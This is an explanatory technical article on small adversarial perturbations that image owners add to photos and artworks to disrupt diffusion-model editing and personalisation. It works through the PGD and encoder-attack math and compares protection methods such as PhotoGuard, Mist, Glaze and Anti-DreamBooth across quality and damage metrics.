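# Small Adversarial Perturbations That Degrade Diffusion Models

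## How diffusion models use an image, and how a perturbation is computed

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that makes images by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, is a well-known example. These models can create a picture from a written description or alter an existing photograph on instruction. A user can also train them on a handful of examples to reproduce a particular face, object or style of painting. The photographers and painters whose work is used in these ways often have not agreed to it.

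An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small to notice, that is computed to make a model fail. Researchers first studied such changes as a weakness of image classifiers. The owner of an image can exploit the same weakness in a diffusion model by adding a perturbation before publishing the image, so that the model produces something useless when given it. The first papers to try this on Stable Diffusion and similar models appeared in February 2023. Two of them, *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) by Liang, Wu and colleagues and *Glaze* (2023), dealt with the imitation of paintings, while *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) by Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues dealt with doctored photographs.

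### The diffusion process

In the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training starts from real images and buries them in Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) over $T = 1000$ steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because their combined effect has a closed form:

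$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to the range −1 to 1, and $n$ is freshly drawn noise with as many values as the image. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.72 and the noise about 0.69 at step 250, so the two are roughly equal a quarter of the way through. By step 1000, the image's weight has fallen to 0.006.

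The denoiser is a neural network that takes the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its error is the denoising loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,n}\,\lVert\, n - n_\theta(x_t, t)\,\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random steps and random draws of noise. Each training iteration picks an image and a step, adds noise, compares the network's prediction with the noise added, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back from step 1000 to step 0. At each step it subtracts some of the predicted noise and then, except at the last step, adds a smaller amount of new noise. Two runs with different random seeds therefore produce different pictures.

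A diffusion model also implicitly assigns a probability to every image. Ho and colleagues derive the denoising loss from an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability, after dropping some weighting factors. Very roughly, images with a lower denoising loss are more likely under the model.

Doing all this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that training the strongest pixel-space diffusion models of the time would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card. They reduce the computation by compressing the image first. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into an image that looks nearly the same as the original. If the encoder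 shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The noising formula and the loss stay the same, with $z$ in place of $x$. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors, and extra layers in the denoiser (cross-attention layers) use those vectors in each prediction.

This design matters for perturbations for two reasons. Any image a user supplies must pass through the encoder before reaching the denoiser. Several diffusion models may also share the same encoder, because developers can train the encoder and decoder once and reuse them, as Rombach and colleagues recommend.

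### How a published image gets into the model

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simplest way to edit an existing picture with a diffusion model. The user adds noise to the picture only part of the way, up to a point $t_0$ between 0 (the picture itself) and 1 (pure noise), and the model denoises it from there. The noise hides fine detail but leaves the broad layout, so the result keeps the composition while the model fills in the rest. More noise gives a more realistic picture that resembles the original less. Meng and colleagues found that values of $t_0$ from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for their inputs, which were mostly rough coloured strokes or crude collages.

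A latent diffusion model makes the same edit by encoding the image, partially noising the result, denoising it under a text prompt, and decoding it. In an example from Salman and colleagues, the model turns a white cow on a beach into a black one. In inpainting, the user draws a mask to set which region will be edited, and the program keeps the rest of the picture fixed. Salman and colleagues also show a photograph of two men watching tennis that becomes a wedding photograph, with only the heads kept from the original.

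Personalisation puts published images to a different use, as training data. In textual inversion, the method of Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, the user collects three to five pictures of an object or a style and leaves the model's weights alone. The only thing that changes is one new word. Text encoders represent each word by a vector, and the method searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$" fit the pictures:

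$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,t,\,n}\,\lVert\, n - n_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\,\rVert^2$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt with $v$ in the place of the new word. This is the denoising loss again, now with the word as the thing to adjust. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 optimisation steps, after which the user can write the invented word into any prompt.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) also needs three to five pictures but adjusts the whole model. The user labels each picture with a rare string and a class name, as in "a [V] dog", and continues training the model on the denoising loss. With this loss alone, the model gradually loses the ability to generate other dogs, so *DreamBooth* adds a second loss term computed on about a thousand images of dogs generated by the original model. About 1,000 training steps are enough, and they take about five minutes on an A100 graphics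 card. In the paper's user study, participants preferred DreamBooth's likeness of the subject in 68% of answers and textual inversion's in 22%.

LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for such fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it for language models in *LoRA*. The method freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The technique has since become common for personalising diffusion models, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*.

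Editing and personalisation pose different problems for an image owner. Editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. In personalisation, the model user trains the model on the perturbed images for hundreds or thousands of steps to reduce the denoising loss, and so trains against the perturbation, possibly without knowing it is there.

### An adversarial example without a label

For a classifier, the definition of an adversarial example is short. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier with loss $L$, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Then look for

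$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The condition under the maximum is the budget. It requires that $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, not exceed $\epsilon$. The perturbation succeeds if it changes the label, which takes one run of the classifier to check.

None of this carries over directly to a diffusion model, because there is no correct label to flip. The output is a picture, which can be wrong in many ways and degrees, and it changes with the random seed even for the same input. Liang and colleagues propose defining the adversarial example by probability instead. They choose the $\delta$ within the budget that minimizes $p_\theta(x+\delta)$, the probability of the perturbed image under the model. The image should become very improbable under the model but still look like a painting to a person.

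$p_\theta$ cannot be computed exactly for a diffusion model, so Liang and colleagues' method, AdvDM, maximises the training loss, averaged over random draws of noise, instead of minimising $p_\theta$ directly. This substitution is reasonable, but the training loss comes from an upper bound on the negative log-probability, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. A high loss therefore does not prove that the image has become improbable, let alone that a model user will get a bad picture from it.

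For that reason, the perturbation has to be evaluated on the pictures the model generates. Liang and colleagues split the model's work into a condition stage, which extracts something from the image (a new word vector in textual inversion, a noisy latent in editing), and a generation stage, which makes pictures from it. They use the loss to compute the perturbation, then measure the generated pictures.

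Randomness also complicates the comparison, since a bad edit may just come from an unlucky random seed. Salman and colleagues therefore search for a seed that gives a realistic edit of the clean image, then edit the perturbed image with the same seed. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the damage. The procedure slightly favors the perturbation, though, because the seed was chosen to suit the clean image, and a real user who dislikes the first result can try another seed.

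### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

The usual way of finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image contains one number for every pixel value, namely the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, delivers all of these numbers in one pass. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

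$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns to the edge of the budget any value that has strayed outside it. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

Take a single pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, a step of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. These are the settings of Liang and colleagues, who run 40 steps. One step is then one brightness level, and the value may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the signs of the gradient come out as follows:

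| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after the step | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 3 | − | 121 | 121 |
| 4 to 10 | + each time | 122, 123, … 128 | 128 |
| 11 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 12 | − | 127 | 127 |

At step 11 the gradient would still raise the pixel value, but 129 is nine levels from the original, so clipping returns it to 128. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255, which matters only for very dark and very bright pixels. The reversal at step 3 is typical of diffusion models. Each step uses new random noise, so the gradient is noisy, and where it is close to zero its sign can flip from one step to the next. Running more steps averages out some of this noise.

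A perturbation limited to eight levels out of 255 is much smaller than the random noise used in the diffusion process. On the scale from −1 to 1, the limit is about 0.06. At step 250 of the noising schedule, the formula reduces this to 0.045, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.69, about fifteen times as much. However, the perturbation can be chosen so that its small changes all raise the loss. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. If every $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, all the terms are positive, and a 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 of them. With random noise, positive and negative terms largely cancel. Only experiments can show whether this difference is enough for the perturbation to affect the model despite the larger noise.

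The same sum explains why PGD discards the size of the gradient. If each value may move by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every value the full $\epsilon$ in its favourable direction. The older fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, which would move the pixel above straight to 128. But the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide eight levels away, so PGD recomputes it after every small step.

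PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better. They tested classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and CIFAR10), so the finding may not hold for a diffusion model, which has a random loss and a much longer computation.

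The objective that PGD optimises is a separate choice. An untargeted objective raises a loss without specifying what should go wrong; the main example is maximising the denoising loss. A targeted objective minimises the distance to a wrong result chosen in advance, so the step takes a minus sign. Salman and colleagues, for instance, push the encoder's output for a photograph towards its output for a plain grey image. Targeting gives the image owner some control over what the failure looks like, but requires choosing a good target.

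### Image owner and model user

All of these computations require the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An image owner who has downloaded Stable Diffusion has full, or "white-box", access. If the model runs on a company's servers and accepts images only through an interface, the owner can submit pictures and see the outputs but cannot backpropagate. The owner can then only estimate useful directions from many queries, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Losing access to the gradient can make attacks much less effective, even against classifiers. A CIFAR10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations kept 46% accuracy when the attacker could use its gradients, and over 64% when the attacker had to work from another model.

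The words "attacker" and "defender" are confusing in this field because papers use them differently. In work on classifiers, the attacker is the person who perturbs the image. Peng and colleagues call that person the defender and call the person who runs the diffusion model the attacker, while Salman and colleagues describe their own perturbations as attacks on the model. *Glaze* avoids both words and calls the two parties the artist and the mimic. The mimic scrapes the artist's work from the web and fine-tunes an openly available model on it. "Image owner" and "model user" are neutral names for the same two parties.

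The model user has the advantage of acting after the image owner. The owner computes one perturbation, publishes the image and cannot change the copies that other people have saved. The model user then chooses the model, prompt, seed and method of editing or personalisation, none of which the owner knew when computing the perturbation. The model user can also resize or compress the image first, or purify it with a process meant to remove the perturbation and keep the content. Models released later may also lack the weakness that the perturbation exploits.

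## When a perturbation counts as small and a model as degraded

An image owner wants a perturbation to leave the published picture looking right but make whatever a model user creates from it turn out badly. Peng and colleagues propose judging methods on both, along with the computation required and robustness to processing. Neither the picture's appearance nor the damage to the output is easy to measure. The budget limits the change to each pixel value, but people look at whole pictures, and a change that is invisible in foliage can stand out on a cheek. Papers measure damage to the output with more than ten different scores, and a perturbation can do well on one and badly on another.

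### Measuring the change to the image

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) turns the average squared change into decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared change over all pixel values on the 0–255 scale, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by the full budget of 8/255, each squared change is 64 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64)$, or about 30 dB. This is the lowest PSNR possible within that budget, because no value can change by more. The minimum is about 36 dB at 4/255 and 24 dB at 16/255, so doubling the budget lowers it by about 6 dB.

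Actual perturbations stay above these floors because many pixel values change by less than the limit. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured eight methods on photographs of faces and found 38.4 to 41.5 dB at 4/255 and 27.1 to 29.0 dB at 16/255. These figures correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 2 to 3 brightness levels out of the 4 allowed, and 9 to 11 out of 16.

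PSNR ignores where in the picture the change falls. Structural similarity (SSIM) takes some account of it by comparing small patches. For a patch $x$ of the original and the matching patch $y$ of the perturbed image, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The score for the picture is the average over patches, and 1 means identical. Take a perturbation with a typical change of 6 levels that has nothing to do with the picture's content and leaves the mean brightness alone. Its PSNR is 32.6 dB wherever it lands. In a textured patch whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 40 levels, SSIM stays at 0.99. In a perfectly flat patch it drops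 to 0.62 (with the usual $C_2$ of 58.5).

A third measure, LPIPS, runs both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and takes a weighted sum of the differences between the network's internal activations, with the weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. Glaze limits LPIPS instead of the per-pixel change.

These measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, has one version that targets the encoder and a slower one that targets the whole diffusion process. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both at a budget of 8/255. The encoder version had the lower PSNR (31.7 dB against 33.2 dB), so it made the larger change. But it also had the lower LPIPS (0.09 against 0.18), which would make it the less visible of the two.

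### Flat colours, faces and strange textures

The SSIM example suggests that drawings with large areas of a single colour are a hard case. The Glaze team warns on its website that the changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, though version 2.0 reduced the problem. In *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) write that most earlier methods degrade the look of the artworks they are meant to protect. Their method adjusts the strength of the perturbation using a map of the areas human eyes are most sensitive to.

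Skin is another smooth surface, and people look at faces closely. In *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (AAAI 2026), Mi, Tang and colleagues described the "strange textures" that PhotoGuard, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak spread over whole photographs. (Mist is a successor to AdvDM that adds an attack on the encoder; Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak aim to spoil DreamBooth training.) According to the paper, owners of face photos would generally find the budgets common in earlier papers, 11/255 and 17/255, unacceptable.

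Their method, VCPro, reduces visibility in two ways. The image owner first marks the part that matters, such as the face, with a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If $\Delta$ is the denoiser's error, the noise added minus the noise predicted, the perturbation raises

$$\ell = \lVert \Delta\odot m\rVert^2 - \lVert \Delta\odot(1-m)\rVert^2$$

which pushes the error up inside the mask and holds it down elsewhere. VCPro also gives up looking for the strongest perturbation within the budget. It looks for the least visible one that still gets $\ell$ above a threshold, by minimising $c\,D - \ell$, where $D$ measures the change to the coarse, low-frequency part of the image and $c$ sets how much visibility counts. The reason for singling out low frequencies is that people notice changes there more easily.

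On face photographs from the VGGFace2 collection, with a budget of 8/255, VCPro reached a PSNR of 35.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.90, while Anti-DreamBooth scored 32.4 dB and 0.82. Even with a budget of 16/255, VCPro's PSNR was 32.6 dB, slightly better than Anti-DreamBooth's at half the budget, so the budget alone is a poor measure of how much a method changes an image. VCPro also degraded the model less. On LIQE, an automatic quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), pictures from a DreamBooth model scored 3.95 after training on clean photographs, 1.03 after training on photographs with Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation and 2.06 with VCPro's.

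Mi and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare images in pairs and say which looked better. Participants preferred VCPro's images to those of five earlier methods in 68% to 96% of votes. They preferred the clean photographs to VCPro's versions in 64% of votes on VGGFace2 and 77% on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and most of the other votes were ties. This test is stricter than ordinary viewing, because someone who sees a portrait online has no clean copy to compare it with. Still, most participants could evidently see a difference at 35 to 39 dB, even though VCPro was designed to hide it.

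In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) asked 71 people, 45 artists and 26 viewers, how much visible change artists would accept. The test images were 20 unpublished digital portraits that Januseva had drawn on coloured backgrounds. The researchers processed them with Glaze, Mist and Nightshade (a tool from the Glaze team that aims to make models learn a wrong meaning for a word), trained one LoRA on each version with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and showed respondents the results. Respondents rated how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals, then said whether they would apply that protection to a drawing.

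| Protection | Rated similarity of imitations | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 38% |
| Glaze, high | 28% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 45% |
| Nightshade and Glaze | 43% | 48% |
| Mist, low | 33% | 76% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 79% |
| Mist, high | 9% | 49% |

Among artists alone, 82% would use Mist at its default strength, although Januseva and Zarina judged its changes the most visible of the three tools. Visible artefacts were the most common reason for refusing Mist at its default and high settings. For every other setting, people who refused mostly thought the protection was too weak. Respondents seem to have tolerated visible changes in exchange for protection. The question covered appearance and protection together, though, so the 79% figure is not the share who found the changes invisible. All the drawings came from one artist, and even the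 LoRA trained on unprotected drawings produced only a moderate likeness.

### Scores for the output

What counts as a bad output depends on the task. After personalisation on portraits, an output is bad if the person is not recognisable, and after personalisation on paintings, it is bad if the style is wrong. In editing, where the user supplies a picture and an instruction, a bad output can lose the picture's content or fail to follow the instruction. Peng and colleagues define a perturbation's effectiveness as the score of a model trained on the clean images minus the score of the same model trained on the perturbed ones. Without the clean score for comparison, a bad score after perturbation may only mean that the model was bad at the task.

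The most common score for personalisation is FID, which compares two sets of images, usually the generated pictures and real pictures of the same subject. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

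A higher FID after perturbation usually means worse imitation. But FID rises with any systematic difference, including a change of background that no user would mind, and estimates from small sets of images tend to be too high. Some papers also use FID to compare perturbed inputs with the originals, in which case the image owner wants a low score. This comparison can distinguish methods that PSNR and SSIM barely separate. When Mi and colleagues tested MetaCloak and Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2, the two had nearly the same PSNR and SSIM, but their FIDs were 204 and 96.

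Precision is a simpler measure that uses similar features. Each real image's features are the centre of a ball that extends to one of its nearest real neighbours, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. If precision drops, fewer generated images look like plausible members of the real set.

For portraits, researchers often run a face detector on the outputs and report how often it finds no face. When it finds one, a face-recognition network such as ArcFace turns the face into a vector, and the identity score is that vector's cosine similarity to vectors from real photographs of the person. The two numbers need to be read together because a perturbation that ruins most of the faces may leave only the best outputs to be scored for identity, inflating the score.

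CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, can compare an output with either other images or the prompt. It is convenient but can miss important details. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an unedited photograph had a higher CLIP similarity to a description that included a crown than a correct edit that showed the crown. CLIP also differed from human judgment in Januseva and Zarina's survey. People put the likeness at 58% for the unprotected LoRA and 17% for default Mist, whereas CLIP similarity to the original drawings fell only from 96% to 89%. For Nightshade, CLIP similarity rose very slightly, although people saw less likeness.

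Human comparison avoids these problems if participants are asked the right question. In Mi and colleagues' study, participants recognised at least 91% of the textual-inversion outputs from protected images as synthetic for every method. But the results table doesn't include the rate for outputs from clean photographs, and people may well recognise many of those as synthetic too.

### Eight methods at equal budgets

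Ye and colleagues' comparison includes the clean baseline and covers more methods under the same conditions than papers introducing a new method usually do. They took 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 artists from WikiArt, a collection of paintings. For each person or artist, they perturbed four images at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, with a step of 1/255, and kept four others clean for reference. They then trained a DreamBooth model on each perturbed set and scored the pictures it generated.

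The eight methods were AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist, SDS, ASPL, FSMG, SimAC and MetaCloak. SDS computes an AdvDM-like objective faster. ASPL and FSMG are the two variants of Anti-DreamBooth, and SimAC and MetaCloak target personalisation from face photographs. The table shows the results for portraits. Training on clean photographs gave an FID of 200.

| Method | Input PSNR, 4/255 | Input PSNR, 16/255 | Output FID, 4/255 | Output FID, 8/255 | Output FID, 16/255 |
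|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 40.7 | 27.9 | 270 | 330 | 403 |
| ASPL | 38.4 | 27.1 | 289 | 339 | 417 |
| FSMG | 38.6 | 29.0 | 280 | 313 | 362 |
| MetaCloak | 41.5 | 27.5 | 275 | 373 | 449 |
| Mist | 40.3 | 27.4 | 285 | 376 | 439 |
| PhotoGuard | 40.1 | 27.2 | 266 | 355 | 422 |
| SDS | 40.1 | 27.2 | 277 | 367 | 443 |
| SimAC | 39.2 | 28.1 | 324 | 356 | 393 |

(The paper's own breakdown by budget lists a clean FID of 283. That is exactly the average of the eight results at 4/255, so it is probably a slip.)

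Every method raised the FID even at the smallest budget, and larger budgets raised it further. The ranking of the methods changed with the budget. SimAC did the most damage at 4/255 but ranked seventh at 16/255, where MetaCloak did the most. This is partly because perturbations with equal budgets are not equally visible. At 4/255, ASPL's perturbation had twice the mean squared error of MetaCloak's, and at 16/255, FSMG changed the input least and also affected the output least.

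Averaged over the four budgets, the perturbations raised FID by 64% to 91% on portraits but by only 18% to 29% on paintings. The clean FID for paintings was already 321, so the DreamBooth models' images were further from the real pictures to begin with and had less quality to lose.

The choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of method. At 4/255 on portraits, AdvDM and PhotoGuard had almost the same FID (270 and 266), but the AdvDM outputs scored 1.15 on LIQE, close to the worst possible score, while the PhotoGuard outputs scored 2.43, not far below the clean model's 2.92. On BRISQUE, another automatic quality score, where lower is better, portraits from AdvDM, ASPL and FSMG averaged 3.2, 6.2 and −3.2 over the budgets, all better than the clean model's 9.8. The same three sets scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on LIQE. BRISQUE relies on statistics of natural photographs, and a damaged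 picture can apparently match them quite well.

Ye and colleagues also found large differences between people in the dataset, which they attributed mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training photographs. An image owner can therefore learn rather little about their own pictures from an average over 50 people.

### Different, worse, or not what the user wanted

Papers call a perturbation successful when the output differs from what the model would have made from the clean image, when the output looks worse, or when the model's user does not get what they wanted. These are different outcomes, and editing studies often measure only the first. They edit the clean and perturbed images with the same prompt and seed and report the PSNR or LPIPS between the two results. They count a low PSNR or a high LPIPS as protection.

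Dong and colleagues object that many different edits can satisfy the same instruction. They ask a model to "make her a witch". From the clean photograph, it produces a woman in heavy witch makeup. From two perturbed versions, one made with PhotoGuard and the other with a method that disturbs the denoiser's cross-attention, it produces a woman with features such as a pointed hat. Both of these edits follow the instruction, but their PSNRs against the clean edit are 14.5 and 21.3 dB, which would suggest that one perturbation worked far better than the other.

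Under one proposal, an edit counts as stopped if it misses the instruction or if its quality is too poor to use. Two multimodal language models judge each edit, and both must agree before it counts as stopped. The share of stopped edits is the immunization success rate. To check the judges, three people rated 150 edits. They agreed with the models on the final verdict 74% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. The models are thus about as good as another person at judging edits, but two people still disagree about a quarter of the time on whether the protection worked.

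Gu and colleagues measured this success rate for nine earlier methods at 8/255, using 500 images and two editing models, Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix (which follows written editing instructions). On Stable Diffusion 3, Mist changed the output far more than the encoder version of PhotoGuard did (LPIPS 0.53 against 0.33), but their success rates were nearly the same, at 56% and 58%. AdvDM's LPIPS was close to Mist's, at 0.54, but its success rate was 84%. With instructions that weren't used to compute the perturbations, AdvDM's LPIPS only fell to 0.52, while its success rate fell to 68%. LPIPS is therefore a weak predictor of whether an edit fails.

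Random noise within the same budget is a useful baseline, but few papers include it. In Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, random noise gave an LPIPS of 0.28, while EditShield, the weakest of the nine optimised methods on this measure, reached only 0.32. Much of the "protection" in a table of LPIPS values may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to any change in the input.

The main results tables in both papers give no success rate for edits of clean images, so some of the failed edits may be due to the editor rather than the perturbation. In Gu and colleagues' test on InstructPix2Pix, all nine earlier methods scored between 77% and 91%, a suspiciously narrow range. Success rates from different papers are not comparable. Dong and colleagues, using different images and judges, had measured 48% for EditShield on the same model, where Gu and colleagues measured 77%.

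### Perturbed images that follow the prompt more closely

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited clean and protected images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five random seeds, and measured how well each result matched the prompt. On average, the edits of protected images matched the prompt better than the edits of clean ones. This is the most awkward result for image owners, because a perturbation that obstructs editing should make the match worse.

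The first experiment used PhotoGuard on Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, a language model wrote one prompt close to the original caption and one far from it. For a picture of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt describes a boy in a blue shirt and a brick house, and the far prompt describes two cats on a couch. The researchers scored how well each edit matched its prompt with CLIP-S, a rescaled CLIP similarity, and PAC-S++, a related score trained to agree better with human judgement. In a second experiment, they used the model to change photographs and WikiArt paintings to another art style. The table shows how often the edit of the protected image matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean one.

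| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for photographs | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, new style for paintings | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, new style for paintings | 54% | 57% |

A perturbation with no effect on the match would score about 50%, or slightly more because ties count. Mist and Glaze score close to that, so the results show only that they did not worsen the match. For PhotoGuard, the shift is large enough to count as a better match, mainly with prompts that require a big change. Glaze is mainly meant to spoil fine-tuning, which this study did not test.

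Tang and colleagues explain the effect by the way diffusion models treat noise. A perturbed image gives a noisier latent, and the denoiser replaces noisy regions with new content determined by the prompt. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels (about 34 dB), and the match with the prompt again improved in every setting. The effect evidently does not require optimising the perturbation against the model. The experiment makes it plausible that PhotoGuard works in the same way, but does not show it.

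These edits may not be a success for the model user. CLIP-S and PAC-S++ both build on CLIP, which Dong and colleagues describe as weak on detail. Tang and colleagues report that the edited pictures had good BRISQUE scores, but in Ye and colleagues' comparison BRISQUE also favoured pictures that LIQE rated as bad. More importantly, CLIP-S and PAC-S++ compare the output only with the prompt. A picture of two cats on a couch gets full marks even if it keeps nothing of the original photograph, but a user who wanted only that could have generated it without the photograph.

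*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), a later study with the same first author, compared edited images with their originals, using ArcFace for faces, a style-similarity network for artworks and general image features for objects. It also applied the same edits to clean images as a control, because an edit is supposed to change the picture. With InstructPix2Pix and a budget of 12/255, the average similarity to the original after one edit was 0.73 for clean images, 0.45 to 0.47 for PhotoGuard, Mist and a variant of SDS, and 0.27 for AdvDM. The edit itself therefore accounted for about half of the drop from 1 to about 0.46 seen with PhotoGuard, Mist and the SDS variant.

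The two studies used different editing models and budgets, but their results are consistent. In both, the perturbation makes the output depend less on the original picture and more on the prompt. Whether that protects anyone depends on what the model's user wants. Someone faking a photograph of a particular person needs the face to stay recognizable after the edit, so a drop in identity match is a real obstacle, even if the rest of the image follows the prompt well. But someone who wants to turn a painting from the web into a usable picture in another style may not mind, or even notice, that the result looks less like the source.

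## Perturbations aimed at the image encoder

The denoiser of a latent diffusion model works on the latent that the encoder makes from a picture and has no access to the pixels. If a perturbation gives a photograph the latent of something else, every later step starts from the wrong material. The image owner picks a target latent $z_{\text{targ}}$, usually by encoding another picture, and looks for

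$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}} \rVert_2^2$$

At each PGD step, the owner's program encodes the current image, backpropagates the squared distance to the target latent through the encoder, and changes the pixel values to reduce that distance. The computation uses no prompt or random noising step, so the gradient is much steadier than that of the denoising loss. It also doesn't use the denoiser, which saves most of the memory.

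The error in the latent carries into whatever the model user does next. An editing program adds noise to the wrong latent and denoises it, while textual inversion and DreamBooth train on the wrong latent. The denoiser may remove part of the error along with the noise, but it has no clean copy for comparison.

### PhotoGuard

PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, uses this attack with a plain grey image as the target. It allows each pixel value to change by up to 16/255 and takes 200 steps of 2/255. A value can reach that limit in eight steps, so most of the steps are spent finding a better combination of changes.

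The text prompt still works under the encoder attack because it reaches the denoiser through the text encoder and the cross-attention layers, which the attack does not alter. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding photograph of the two men watching tennis, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible artefacts. This makes it less surprising that Tang and colleagues found that edits of PhotoGuard images matched their prompts so well.

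To disrupt the prompt too, Salman and colleagues devised a diffusion attack, which treats the entire editing process as one function $f$ from input picture to output picture:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}} \rVert_2^2$$

The target $x_{\text{targ}}$ is now the picture the model should produce, such as a grey image or random noise. At each PGD step, the program runs the edit, compares the output with the target and backpropagates the difference through the decoder, the denoising steps and the encoder. Because $f$ includes the prompt, PGD can find a perturbation that counteracts it. In the tennis example, the wedding suits disappeared. However, the owner has to choose a prompt for the computation, and the model user will probably type a different one.

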